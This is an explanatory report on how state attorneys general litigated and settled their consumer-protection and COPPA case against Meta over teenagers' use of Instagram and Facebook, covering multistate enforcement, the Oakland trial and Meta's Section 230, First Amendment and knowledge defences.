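# State penalties against Meta and the enforcement of consumer and child-safety law on technology companies

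## How state attorneys general bring cases against technology companies

On 26 August 2026 Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay 47 US states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, and to change how both services work for teenagers. The deal ended a federal trial that had begun eight days earlier. The states had accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms, designing them to encourage compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied breaking any law. The office of Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul ranked the agreement among the largest state consumer-protection settlements in history in *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026).

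State attorneys general brought the case without a federal agency. *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government* (Wilts, Vasant and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as the latest sign that states intend to curb corporate power on their own. No single statute or institution gives a group of state law offices the role of negotiating with one of the world's largest companies.

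### The office and its powers

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the governor, legislature or highest court chooses one in the rest. The offices work together through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a nonpartisan body with 56 members, including the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and five territories.

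An inquiry into a company often starts with a civil investigative demand, a written order to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has filed a lawsuit. A classroom exercise by Peter Brann in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy* illustrates the power and limits of these demands. In the hypothetical case, New Hampshire's two-person consumer division suspects an online retailer of selling its customers' personal data. The division serves a demand and obtains the evidence it hoped for, including an incriminating email from a vice-president, but it has too few people to read the rest of the documents and no money to hire more.

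If the evidence supports a case, the attorney general can sue to enforce the state's own statutes. Under a doctrine called *parens patriae*, the attorney general can also sue on behalf of residents when a company's conduct has hurt their health or economic well-being. Most large cases end in a settlement, which can come before filing or at any point after.

### Why states act together, and how

NAAG's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements* defines a multistate action as two or more attorneys general coordinating investigation and legal action against the same defendant. States usually act together because one office taking on a national company might have to commit most of its enforcement staff to a single case. Brian Frosh, then attorney general of Maryland, called joint actions a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources, according to Kelley Drye's *Attorneys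 General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022). Joint actions also give states more bargaining power, because a company that might outlast one state would have a harder time resisting thirty.

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) traces the modern practice of bringing multistate cases to a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s. The largest example is still the 1998 tobacco settlement, under which cigarette makers have paid 46 states more than $200 billion and stopped marketing to young people. By 2021 the states were reaching about 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year.

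Usually one office, or a handful, does the early investigative work, then proposes a working group and offers to chair it. Dishman (2020), in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, compares the resulting structure to a pyramid. A few lead states at the top, sometimes sitting as an executive committee, organise document review, file the first lawsuits and negotiate with the company. Other offices join regular conference calls, lend staff, split litigation costs and share legal memoranda. New York has led multistate actions twice as often as the next most active state, according to a count by the political scientist Paul Nolette that Dishman cites.

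States get seats on the committee largely by volunteering. In Brann's exercise, one volunteer is Ohio, the retailer's home state. Its chief deputy promptly tells the other states that she hopes the investigation will not become a witch-hunt. Arizona also volunteers, though it had shown little interest in consumer cases before, and the students have to consider whether it just wants the investigative costs and attorneys' fees that committee members recover.

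Only states that sign a settlement receive a share of the money. The states divide it among themselves, and the executive committee often draws up the plan, which causes resentment. Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* describes a panel discussion in which Raoul of Illinois and Edward Manibusan of the Northern Mariana Islands, one of the smallest jurisdictions in any coalition, both worried that committees sometimes choose distributions that are unfair to the other members.

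Defendants want as many states as possible to sign a settlement. A company that pays thirty states remains exposed to the other twenty, so it often asks the lead states to bring in everyone, and the lead states circulate the draft terms to offices that have taken no part in the case. Some of those offices only sign. Dishman calls this piggybacking and objects to it partly because it is unfair to the company. She also objects that, because these cases seldom reach a verdict, a state with a weak claim under its own law can collect alongside states with strong ones without a court testing the difference. Offices that pursue the same well-known companies may also neglect local fraud. And if latecomers can share in the proceeds, the states that do the expensive early work have less reason to do it again. Dishman accepts, however, that pooling lets states with good claims and small budgets bring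 cases they could not bring alone, and that state action has sometimes prompted slow federal agencies to act.

The Meta coalition partly fits the pattern of free-riding. Twenty-nine states were plaintiffs in the federal case, and 51 jurisdictions signed the settlement. But some of the 22 that joined late had done substantial work of their own, so counting them all as free riders would overstate the problem. Tennessee, for example, was already in trial against Meta in a separate case that summer.

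### The laws the states use

Most of these cases rest on UDAP statutes, the state laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices in trade. Every state has one, typically modelled on the federal statute that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Legislators wrote them broadly because they could not list every such practice in advance, so laws that long predate social media can apply to it.

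Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs. A practice is deceptive when it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, for example, attorneys general accused Kellogg, Nabisco and other food companies of making deceptive health and nutrition claims, and the companies agreed to change their advertising nationwide.

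A company can act unfairly without making a false statement. Under the test that Congress wrote for the FTC, and that many states follow, conduct is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A lender that sells a car loan to someone who plainly cannot repay it may act unfairly even if every figure in the contract is accurate. In 2020 states settled with the auto lender Santander Consumer USA over what they called predatory loans to low-income borrowers, and the settlement required the company to consider a borrower's ability to pay. Not every state's statute covers both deception and unfairness, and some states apply older or looser tests of unfairness, so states that sue together over the same conduct are in practice suing under many slightly different laws.

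The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a federal law that requires an online service to obtain a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to general services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. The FTC enforces the act, but a state attorney general who has reason to believe that a company has violated it can also sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents.

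That provision also affects where a coalition files. Each state is a separate sovereign, and as NAAG explains, attorneys general normally file settlements in their own state courts, so a settlement with 40 of them means 40 agreements. When they enforce a federal law, they can file together in one federal court, as the 29 states did against Meta.

Judges developed the claim of public nuisance long before consumer statutes existed. It covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. Classic cases involve blocked roads and polluted rivers. A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to repair the harm or pay for the repair. School districts have brought this claim against social media companies, arguing that the platforms created a mental health crisis in their schools.

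Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from most liability for content that other people post. The states therefore aimed their case at the design of Meta's apps and the company's own statements (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

### What a state can obtain

News reports often lump together four kinds of payment that work differently. A civil penalty punishes the defendant. A statute sets the maximum for each violation, the state keeps the money, and it doesn't have to prove a loss of the same size. Damages compensate for a loss, and the plaintiff has to prove both the loss and its amount. Restitution gives consumers back what the defendant's conduct took from them. Disgorgement makes the defendant give up its profit from the wrong, even if no identifiable customer lost money. These distinctions matter in a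 case about free apps, because users paid no subscription that a court could order the company to refund.

Injunctive terms are the part of a judgment that requires or forbids conduct. In its settlement over a 2017 data breach that affected nearly 150 million people, the credit-reporting company Equifax agreed to a $425 million restitution fund for consumers and paid the states another $175 million. The injunctive terms required it to reorganise its data-security team and adopt policies to ensure that it installed critical software updates.

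Paying one enforcer does not necessarily stop others from bringing claims over the same conduct. Dishman gives the example of Deutsche Bank, whose traders had helped to rig a benchmark interest rate. In 2015 the bank paid American and British authorities more than $2.5 billion in penalties and disgorged profits. In 2017 it settled with 45 attorneys general over the same conduct, and in 2018 it paid $240 million to end a private class action. The states know that a defendant in that position will pay extra for a settlement that ends the matter.

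### From thousands of lawsuits to one judgment

When plaintiffs in different federal districts file similar lawsuits, a panel of judges can send them all to a single judge for pretrial work, so the parties don't have to hand over the same documents and argue the same motions in each case. This arrangement is called multidistrict litigation. The litigation over social media and adolescents, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees in Oakland, California, included 3,137 cases in August 2026. Bansal sorts them into four tracks: minors and parents suing over personal injuries, school districts, the 29 attorneys general, and Native American tribes. Thousands more cases are pending in a parallel proceeding in California's state courts.

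There are too many cases for one judge to try, so the court picks a few for early trial, called bellwethers, in the hope that the verdicts will help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Gonzalez Rogers chose eleven, five of them personal injury suits and six from school districts. The first bellwether ended without a verdict. Breathitt County School District in Kentucky was due to go to trial against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in June 2026, but the four companies settled in May for $27 million in total, of which Meta paid $9 million.

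The attorneys general were therefore to go to trial first. Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, were to try the claims under their own consumer laws, while the COPPA claims of all 29 proceeded together. The California Attorney General gives 18 August as the start of the trial, which the court expected to last six to eight weeks.

Eight jurors heard the case as advisers. Some claims, such as requests for an injunction, carry no right to a jury. In federal court, the judge decides them but may still seat a jury and ask for its opinion. Atkins (2026) reported in May, in *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*, that Gonzalez Rogers planned to seat an advisory jury. Its verdict would have mattered to the public and perhaps to the judge, but she would have been free to disagree with it.

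The judge never had to choose, because the parties asked her to enter a consent judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order once the judge signs it. A judge can hold a company in contempt for breaking a consent judgment, whereas if the company breaks an ordinary settlement, the other side has to sue for breach of contract. Because a consent judgment carries the court's authority, the court reviews its terms. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) sets out the test that federal courts in California apply, which is that the judgment must be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and must not violate the law or public policy. Judges consider both the terms and how the parties reached them. Meta and the states pointed to years of litigation and more than two years of settlement talks between experienced lawyers.

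The test for approving a settlement is not demanding. Both sides want the judge to approve it, and under earlier rulings she presumes that a deal negotiated at arm's length is valid. She also does not decide whether the defendant broke the law. According to the motion, Meta disputed the claims and maintained that it had always acted lawfully. Companies value settling without an admission because an admission would help the next plaintiff. Dishman lists among the drawbacks of settling this way that the public never learns whether the company broke the law. Gonzalez Rogers entered final judgment on the day she received the motion, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

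### The Meta matter in dates

- September 2021: *The Wall Street Journal* publishes reports on Facebook's internal research about Instagram and teenagers.
- 18 November 2021: A bipartisan group of attorneys general announces an investigation.
- 24 October 2023: The states file their complaint in federal court in California.
- 18 August 2026: The trial begins in Oakland.
- 26 August 2026: Meta and the states announce the settlement, and the judge enters the consent judgment.

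## The states' case that Meta misled families and designed for compulsive use

Megan O'Neill, a deputy attorney general for California, gave the states' opening statement in Oakland on 18 August 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026), she told the eight jurors that Meta had built its apps to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the truth. Hooking and holding users correspond to the claim of unfair design, harvesting to the claim under COPPA, and hiding to the claim of deception. A court could have accepted any one of these claims and rejected the others.

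The states gave all three the same motive. Meta earns its money from advertising, and it can show more ads to people who stay longer and come back more often. Teenagers are especially valuable because they may remain customers for decades. In their complaint, the states cited a 2018 internal email that put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at about $270. O'Neill told the jurors that for Meta "kids are the product", and promised to show them a company study titled "The young ones are the best ones".

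### Why the states attacked design and not posts

If a 14-year-old sees a post that encourages starvation dieting, a lawsuit over that post would hold Meta responsible for something another user wrote, and Section 230 would probably defeat it. Section 230 is less likely to block a lawsuit over a feed that never ends, because Meta's engineers built the feed. It is even less likely to block a deception claim, which concerns Meta's own statements.

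Bansal quotes Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, who thinks courts once read Section 230 as a "blank check" for the industry but are becoming more sceptical of companies' claims of immunity. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes how its writer first expected judges to throw the case out under Section 230 or the First Amendment, but later concluded that judges and juries were coming to accept that neither protects harmful design.

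Focusing on design rather than content also made the case easier to prove. Everyone who opened Instagram got the same basic features, so the states did not have to reconstruct what each teenager had seen. But design and content are hard to separate completely, because a recommendation algorithm is part of the design and it delivers other people's posts. Meta made this argument throughout the litigation.

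### Public assurances and internal figures

The states alleged that Meta deceived the public by saying its products were safe for young people and not designed to encourage addictive use, when its own staff had evidence to the contrary. Much of that evidence was blacked out in the complaint the states first filed. California released an unredacted version on 27 November 2023, according to Tech Policy Press.

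Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2021 that she disagreed with calling the product addictive and that Meta did not build products that way. The states contrasted such assurances with Meta's internal research on users who struggled to control their time on the apps.

One of the states' examples of misleading information involves statistics that may have been accurate. Meta regularly reports how much content breaks its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that bullying and harassment made up between 0.05% and 0.06% of content views on Instagram. A parent who read that figure could reasonably have concluded that bullying was very rare there.

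Meta's staff also measured harm on Instagram through a large 2021 survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which asked users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. More than a quarter said they had witnessed bullying, and about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances.

Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. The published figure is a share of views and counts only posts that break Meta's written rules. The survey counted people and let them decide what bullying was. The two figures can differ widely. For example, a teenager who looks at 300 posts a day sees 2,100 a week, and if 0.05% of them are bullying, that is about one such post every week. The states argued that Meta knew this and published only the reassuring number. Under consumer law, a company can deceive people with a true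 statement that leaves a false impression, so the states did not have to show that Meta's figures were wrong.

Senior executives had heard the same criticism from inside the company. On 5 October 2021 Arturo Béjar, then a contractor working on safety at Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other leaders about the survey results. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week, that only 1% of those people reported the content to Meta, and that Meta removed it in 2% of the reported cases. By those figures, Meta removed the content for two of every 10,000 people who had a bad experience. The email is important to the states' case because it makes it hard to argue that the survey never reached the people speaking publicly for Meta.

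The survey relied on what people remembered and chose to call harmful, and it recorded bad experiences over a week rather than injuries to health. It is therefore better evidence that Meta's public reports were incomplete than that Instagram made anyone ill.

The states made a related argument about safety tools, which Meta often cited when critics said it was neglecting teenagers. Instagram launched one of them, a prompt to take a break, in December 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the Senate. The prompt was off by default. George Volichenko, a data scientist who spent just under a year on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, told the court that 0.165% of teenagers turned it on, or about one in 600.

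Optional settings rarely attract many users, so low uptake alone would not prove bad faith. Volichenko's account of his manager's response to the figures was more damaging. He testified that his manager told him not to worry about them because "the team exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits", according to Bloomberg's report of the hearing, quoted by Platformer. This is one employee's recollection of a conversation, and the manager may not have spoken for the company. But if Meta did value the tools mainly as a legal defence, its public references to them were misleading.

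### Features that are said to prolong use

For the unfairness claim, the states had to show, among other things, that teenagers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. In her opening, O'Neill said Meta had studied young people's constant search for rewards, sensitivity to social feedback and still-developing impulse control, and had discussed how Instagram could respond to those traits. If so, the company was relying on traits that make the harm difficult for teenagers to avoid, which undercuts an argument Meta could make, that a teenager who dislikes an app can stop using it just as an adult can.

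The states' complaint went through the features one by one, beginning with the recommendation algorithms, which select posts using data about what each person has watched, liked or lingered over. The states compared the resulting feed to a slot machine. Most posts are dull and a few are delightful, and users keep looking because they cannot tell when the next good one will come. Psychologists call this a variable reward schedule, which is known to sustain a habit better than a reward that comes every time.

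Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the screen, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video without any action from the viewer. With both features, the user continues unless they make an effort to stop, which is a particular problem for someone whose self-control is still developing.

Other features bring people back after they have left. Notifications interrupt teenagers in class, over homework or at night with sounds, vibrations and badges. Instagram's Stories vanish after 24 hours and live broadcasts can be over in minutes, so a teenager who stays away for a day may miss something all their friends have seen. The states argued that Meta was exploiting teenagers' fear of missing out.

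"Like" counts give teenagers a public score that they can check repeatedly and compare with their friends' scores. The states had evidence that Meta faced a choice between well-being and revenue over these counts. In an experiment known as Project Daisy, Meta tried hiding them after research had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. According to evidence from the attorneys general that Platformer describes, Meta estimated that hiding the counts would cost about 1% of its advertising revenue, and then decided against hiding them by default. Meta has long maintained that the study's results were inconclusive, and the revenue estimate does not show that money was the reason for the decision.

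The states objected to appearance filters mainly for their effect on young people's body image, and less for their effect on time spent. Meta had temporarily blocked filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and some staff wanted a permanent ban. According to the complaint, Zuckerberg rejected the ban in April 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. A vice-president wrote that she did not think this was the right call given the risks.

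The complaint is most persuasive when the features are considered together. Newspapers, television channels and games all try to hold attention, and few people would call a notification unlawful in itself. The states argued that Meta combined these techniques, aimed them at an age group it had studied closely, and kept them after its staff had warned of harm. They most needed scientific evidence for this argument, because a feature can keep teenagers on an app for longer without making them ill.

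### Children under 13

The COPPA claim required much less scientific evidence. Meta's terms bar children under 13, so the company did not seek their parents' consent. If it actually knew that particular users were under 13 and kept collecting their data, it broke the law whether or not the apps harmed them.

The states' complaint called the presence of millions of under-13s on Instagram an "open secret" within Meta. The states cited an internal report, presented to Zuckerberg, that estimated four million such users, and charts in which Meta boasted of Instagram's reach among 11- and 12-year-olds. Meta's age-estimation software had identified millions of accounts as belonging to children. The states also cited discussions in which researchers tried to avoid discovering under-13s in their studies, which suggests that the researchers understood the legal implications of finding them.

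Instagram's sign-up process made it easy for children to join. Instagram did not ask new users for their age until December 2019. After that, it asked for a date of birth and generally accepted the answer, although Meta acknowledged in internal documents that children regularly lied.

COPPA's knowledge standard concerns whether a company knows that a given account belongs to a child, so Meta could reply that knowing many children use a service is not enough. The states' best evidence was therefore about individual accounts. They alleged that between early 2019 and mid-2023, Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13 users on Instagram and disabled only a fraction of the accounts. O'Neill told the jurors that when Meta found that a Facebook user was under 13, it disabled that person's Facebook account but left the linked Instagram account running. In such a case, Meta had already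 concluded that the user was a child, so it could hardly claim to be unsure of the same person's age on Instagram.

Platformer, which had doubted the rest of the lawsuit, judged that the attorneys general had Meta "dead to rights" on this claim. They probably did for accounts that Meta had already identified. It is harder to say how many more accounts a court would have added based on reports and software estimates. That number mattered a great deal because penalties are calculated per violation.

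The states wanted orders against Meta as well as money. Bansal lists those they were expected to request, including age restrictions, an end to infinite scroll and the deletion of algorithms that Meta had built on children's data. Deleting the algorithms would have deprived the company of what it had gained from the data as well as the data itself.

### Eight days in Oakland

In Oakland, four states tried their consumer claims before the advisory jury, alongside the COPPA claims of all 29 states. The consumer claims of the other 25 were to wait for later trials. Franks called the trial "the first real test of the federal litigation's merits". It could also have been very expensive for Meta. On the eve of opening statements, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Meta social media trial* that California's lawyer had given the court a figure of $193 billion.

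The states argued that Meta had repeatedly faced choices between safety and growth, and that "profits won". They alleged that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger, as Ruwitch (2026) summarises in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*. Meta's lawyers called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. They accepted that some children lie about their age and that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on the apps, so the two sides argued mostly about what Meta had done in response and what it had told the public.

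Béjar, the first witness, was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, where he became known for his work against cyberbullying, and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. He testified that, contrary to Meta's public statements, the company was not using its safety research to improve its products. For example, he said, engineers had good ideas for keeping content about eating disorders away from young users, but by the end of the review process each idea had been "whittled down to a little pebble". He also testified that Meta judged its products by how often and how long people used them, since it makes no money from people who step away.

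Béjar was a strong witness on what Meta knew because he had gathered some of the evidence and sent it to the top of the company himself. He could speak with less authority about the years after he left, when Meta introduced separate teen accounts with tighter privacy and messaging settings. Child-safety experts and some other former employees, however, regard such measures as "little more than window dressing" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

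Volichenko testified on Monday 24 August. Mosseri took the stand late the next day and defended the company's record on child safety and privacy. The parties filed their settlement on Wednesday morning, before Zuckerberg, the most prominent expected witness, appeared.

Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* gives much of the credit to a quick-thinking trial lawyer and a close-knit team for the 29 states, who changed strategy in the middle of the trial. The headline refers to a fictional lawyer famous for breaking witnesses on the stand. The deal came within hours of Mosseri's first testimony, so the change of strategy may well have determined when Meta signed, and perhaps how much it paid. But it is unlikely to have produced most of the terms, because Meta and the states had been negotiating for more than two years and an agreement for 51 jurisdictions can't be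 drafted overnight.

### The parallel trial in Tennessee

Meta was also on trial in Tennessee that August, in a case alleging that it had designed Instagram to be addictive. That trial had begun in July 2026, about a month before the one in Oakland. Tennessee had led the original investigation with California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey and Vermont, but in 2023 it was one of nine jurisdictions whose attorneys general sued separately in their own courts instead of joining the coalition's federal lawsuit.

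By suing alone, Tennessee gave up some advantages of a coalition but kept control of its case and did not have to wait for the federal court's schedule. The separate suits increased Meta's risk because a win in Oakland would not have bound a Tennessee court applying Tennessee law, and lawyers in each case had access to any testimony or documents that came out in the other.

The Tennessee trial was still under way when O'Neill addressed the jurors in Oakland. Eight days later Tennessee joined the national settlement, which resolved its claims and those of the other states.

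## Meta's legal defence

Meta tried twice to end the states' case before trial. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that the complaint was legally insufficient even if every allegation was true. Judge Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the unfairness claim but let most of the case continue (*In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, N.D. Cal. 2024). Meta then moved for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence left nothing for a trial to decide. She denied that motion seven weeks before the trial (*In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, N.D. Cal. 2026). Neither ruling decided whether Meta had broken the law.

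### How a court applies Section 230

Meta's main argument was that the states were suing it for publishing. An endless feed, or an alert that a friend has posted, shows people what others have written or filmed. Deciding what to show, in what order and for how long is an editor's job, and Section 230 bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of other people's material. The argument has force because an endless feed keeps teenagers awake only if it contains material they want to see. The states accepted that Section 230 applies to consumer-protection suits by attorneys general, but they argued that Meta's design choices were its own conduct.

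Federal courts in California ask whether the defendant provides an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else supplied the information. Nobody disputed that Meta provides such a service, so most of the argument was about what counts as publishing.

To decide whether a claim can proceed, a judge asks what the company would have had to do to fulfil the duty it allegedly broke. The claim fails if the company would have had to remove, change or monitor users' posts. If it could have left the posts alone, the claim can proceed, even if the plaintiff would not have been harmed without them.

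Two earlier Ninth Circuit cases show the difference. In one, a mother whose son died after buying heroin through a message board could not sue the site, because her claim concerned what users had posted there. In the other, a woman could sue the owner of a modelling website that two rapists had used to find victims, because the owner had allegedly learned about the men from an outside source and could have warned her without changing anyone's profile.

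A company can also lose its protection by helping to make content unlawful, but it keeps the protection if it only provides "neutral tools" that people can use to post or find whatever they like.

### Which features the states could attack

Gonzalez Rogers applied this test to each feature, mostly following her November 2023 ruling in the private plaintiffs' cases.

| Feature | Could it support the unfairness claim? | The judge's reason |
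|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No | Meta would have to publish less of what users post |
| Stories and other vanishing posts | No | How long to publish something is an editorial decision |
| Notifications about users' posts | No | They alert people to other users' content |
| Like counts | No | They add up users' reactions in a neutral way |
| Recommendation algorithms | No | They decide whether, when and to whom to show a post |
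| Appearance filters | Yes | They can harm a child who never posts the picture |
| Ineffective time-limit tools | Yes | Meta could fix them without changing what it publishes |
| Multiple accounts | Yes, for the time being | They can help teenagers get around time limits |

The states argued that Meta knew from Project Daisy that visible like counts encouraged harmful comparison, and that it had made the option to hide them hard to find. Gonzalez Rogers compared the counts to Yelp's star ratings, which the Ninth Circuit had treated as a neutral summary of users' reviews. She found no exception in Section 230 for bad intent, so Meta's knowledge made no difference.

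The states argued that the unpredictable order of recommended posts kept teenagers scrolling whatever the posts were about. She thought this argument helped Meta, because an algorithm that has the same effect with any content is neutral. She also said the states had not explained how Meta could make the algorithm safer without changing which posts it showed to whom. Blaming the posts themselves would not have helped the states, because it would have brought the claim squarely under Section 230.

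As a result, most of the features in the complaint could not make Meta liable for unfair design. The ruling also made it harder to justify an order ending infinite scroll, though the states were still expected to request one at trial.

Meta responded to the rest of the unfairness claim by arguing that users could reasonably avoid any harm. It cited cases in which federal judges in Illinois had rejected claims by people who lost money on casino-style games, because the players had chosen to play. Gonzalez Rogers replied that those cases did not consider minors. She reasoned that a teenager who compulsively dismisses a time-limit reminder may not be making a free choice.

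Meta made a better argument at summary judgment. It argued that if the law protects most of the features, the states have to show that the others caused the harm, and that evidence about social media in general cannot show this. The judge rejected the argument briefly, citing her earlier rulings. In one of them, on the Breathitt County school district's case, she had found evidence of "actionable defects" that encouraged compulsive use and were sufficiently independent of content, according to MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026). The wider dispute over causation includes whether research can separate the effects of individual features.

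### Warnings and Meta's own statements

Section 230 helped Meta much less against the deception claim. In 2024 Meta did not use it against claims that the company had made false statements itself, and challenged those claims on other grounds. It did use Section 230 against claims that it had failed to warn users, arguing that a duty to warn about harmful posts is close to a duty to remove them. The Ninth Circuit had accepted similar reasoning that year in a case about Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that the plaintiffs blamed for bullying.

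Gonzalez Rogers let the failure-to-warn theory proceed "for now", but said she was sceptical. She noted that no court in the parallel social media lawsuits had yet ruled out such theories, and cited trial-court decisions from California, Arkansas, New Mexico, Utah, Vermont and the District of Columbia. The Vermont judge had reasoned that the state was complaining about Meta's silence over its own research, a separate issue from any failure to remove offensive posts.

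Because of this distinction, Gonzalez Rogers let the states introduce evidence about the protected features at trial to challenge what Meta had told the public about safety and addiction, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 fight resurfaces at Meta teen addiction trial* (2026). Evidence about infinite scroll could help prove that Meta misled people when it denied designing for compulsive use, even though the feature could not make Meta liable for unfair design. In July, she had similarly allowed the four states to present evidence that Meta had made false statements about content moderation, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026).

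### The First Amendment and the arrangement of posts

Meta also relied on the First Amendment, which protects choices about what speech to publish and how to arrange it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that when a platform uses editorial judgement to compile other people's posts, the result is the platform's own expression.

The two defences are in tension because Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, while the First Amendment protects what the company itself expresses. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. In their complaint against Meta, the states said that its algorithms promoted no particular message. This weakened Meta's First Amendment claim that the algorithms were its speech, but supported its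 Section 230 claim that they were a neutral tool.

Gonzalez Rogers did not examine this defence at length in either of her two main rulings on the states' case. In the private cases in 2023, she had held that the First Amendment protects the timing and clustering of notifications about a company's own content. Section 230 already covered notifications about users' posts, so there was little room left for a claim that notifications were unfair. But according to Tech Policy Press, the same 2023 decision held that neither law barred a negligence claim based on breaking a statute. At summary judgment she again referred to her earlier orders without further analysis. Whether a government could limit these features by legislation is a separate question.

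### Whether the safety statements were false

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Congress in 2021 that he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive. Meta argued that this statement could not be false, because neither the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual nor the International Classification of Diseases lists "social media addiction". It also argued that an executive cannot knowingly lie about a condition if experts have not agreed that it exists.

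Judge Gonzalez Rogers answered in the Northern District of California's 2026 order that the psychiatric manual was published in 2013 and predated more than a decade of research, and that the association had since defined the term. More importantly, Meta's executives had denied in ordinary language that the apps were addictive, without mentioning a diagnosis. A jury could understand those denials to mean that Meta did not design the apps in ways that caused harmful compulsive use.

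Meta also argued that the states could not combine the beliefs of various employees and attribute them to whoever spoke in public. It counted 13 states whose laws required some form of knowledge. The states responded with evidence about the speakers themselves. Zuckerberg received researchers' findings on "problematic use" by email in 2019, and Mosseri was copied on one message. Asked under oath whether Meta knew that such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, Zuckerberg answered "Yes". This is good evidence that he knew about the problem, though "problematic use" is a looser term than addiction and he could have believed the difference mattered.

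Meta said other statements were opinion or puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable customer would treat as fact. In 2024 Gonzalez Rogers agreed that calling Instagram a "safe and supportive community" was hardly a measurable claim on its own. But a vague statement can still be deceptive if the speaker knows facts that contradict it. Mosseri had called Instagram's negative effect on teenagers "quite small", while an internal document allegedly described the average net effect of Meta's platforms on users as "slightly negative". He had also said that hiding like counts produced a neutral result, but the states alleged that it had reduced harmful comparison in Meta's pilots.

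Meta separately argued that its testimony to Congress was protected under a doctrine that shields people who petition the government. The judge found evidence that Meta had planned to spread its testimony and similar statements to parents and the wider public. She held that repeating a message to Congress does not protect a company that also uses the message in a publicity campaign.

Finally, Meta argued that many statements never influenced anyone's decision to use its apps. It said that investors heard the remarks on earnings calls, and that the states had no consumer surveys showing that people had been misled. Gonzalez Rogers did not require surveys where Meta had flatly denied that its apps were addictive. The states also had an expert who said that consumers depend on a company's assurances when a product is too technical for them to judge. The judge left open for trial which statements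 had mattered to users.

That could have helped Meta. The states had put forward more than a hundred statements, and a genuine dispute over any one of them was enough to defeat Meta's motion. Meta called 62 of them puffery and said 95 were not made in commerce, but neither side had given the judge a definitive list. At trial, the states might therefore have lost on many of the statements even if they had won on others.

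### Whether COPPA applied

Meta said it met neither of COPPA's two conditions, because its services were not directed to children and it did not actually know it was collecting any child's data. It argued that Facebook and Instagram serve a general audience, that most users are adults and that the rules exclude anyone under 13. Meta added that other people had made most of the child-friendly pages the states cited, and that counting those pages would contradict the spirit of Section 230.

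In 2024 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that a court may consider third-party content when deciding whether a service is directed to children. Under the federal rule, courts consider the whole character of a service, including its subject matter, music and actual audience, regardless of who made the content. By 2026 the states also had internal Meta documents. One put Facebook's monthly web visitors under 13 at about five million in the United States and described Google+, a rival network, as "way behind in this segment". Another said that 11- and 12-year-olds "aren't so different" from children of 13 or 14. She found the evidence sufficient for a trial on whether at least part of the service was directed to children.

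Meta argued that suspecting a user is under 13 is not the same as knowing it. When it has such a suspicion, it locks the account and gives the person 30 days to prove otherwise. It had evidence that many locked accounts did not belong to children. An employee had reported that about 70% of accounts whose owners changed their birth date to an age under 13 seemed to be involved in fraud, with the owners hoping that Meta would delete the evidence. Human reviewers also had instructions to lock an account if they were unsure. As for linked accounts, a parent might connect an account to a teenager's to supervise it.

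These explanations weaken the inference that Meta knew the age of every person it locked out. They do less to explain a 2020 internal memo. It said that Meta had given enforcement against under-13s a lower priority because knowing about such users without acting put COPPA compliance at risk, and that this "incentivizes not knowing". Courts treat deliberately avoiding a fact as equivalent to knowing it. Gonzalez Rogers left the question for trial.

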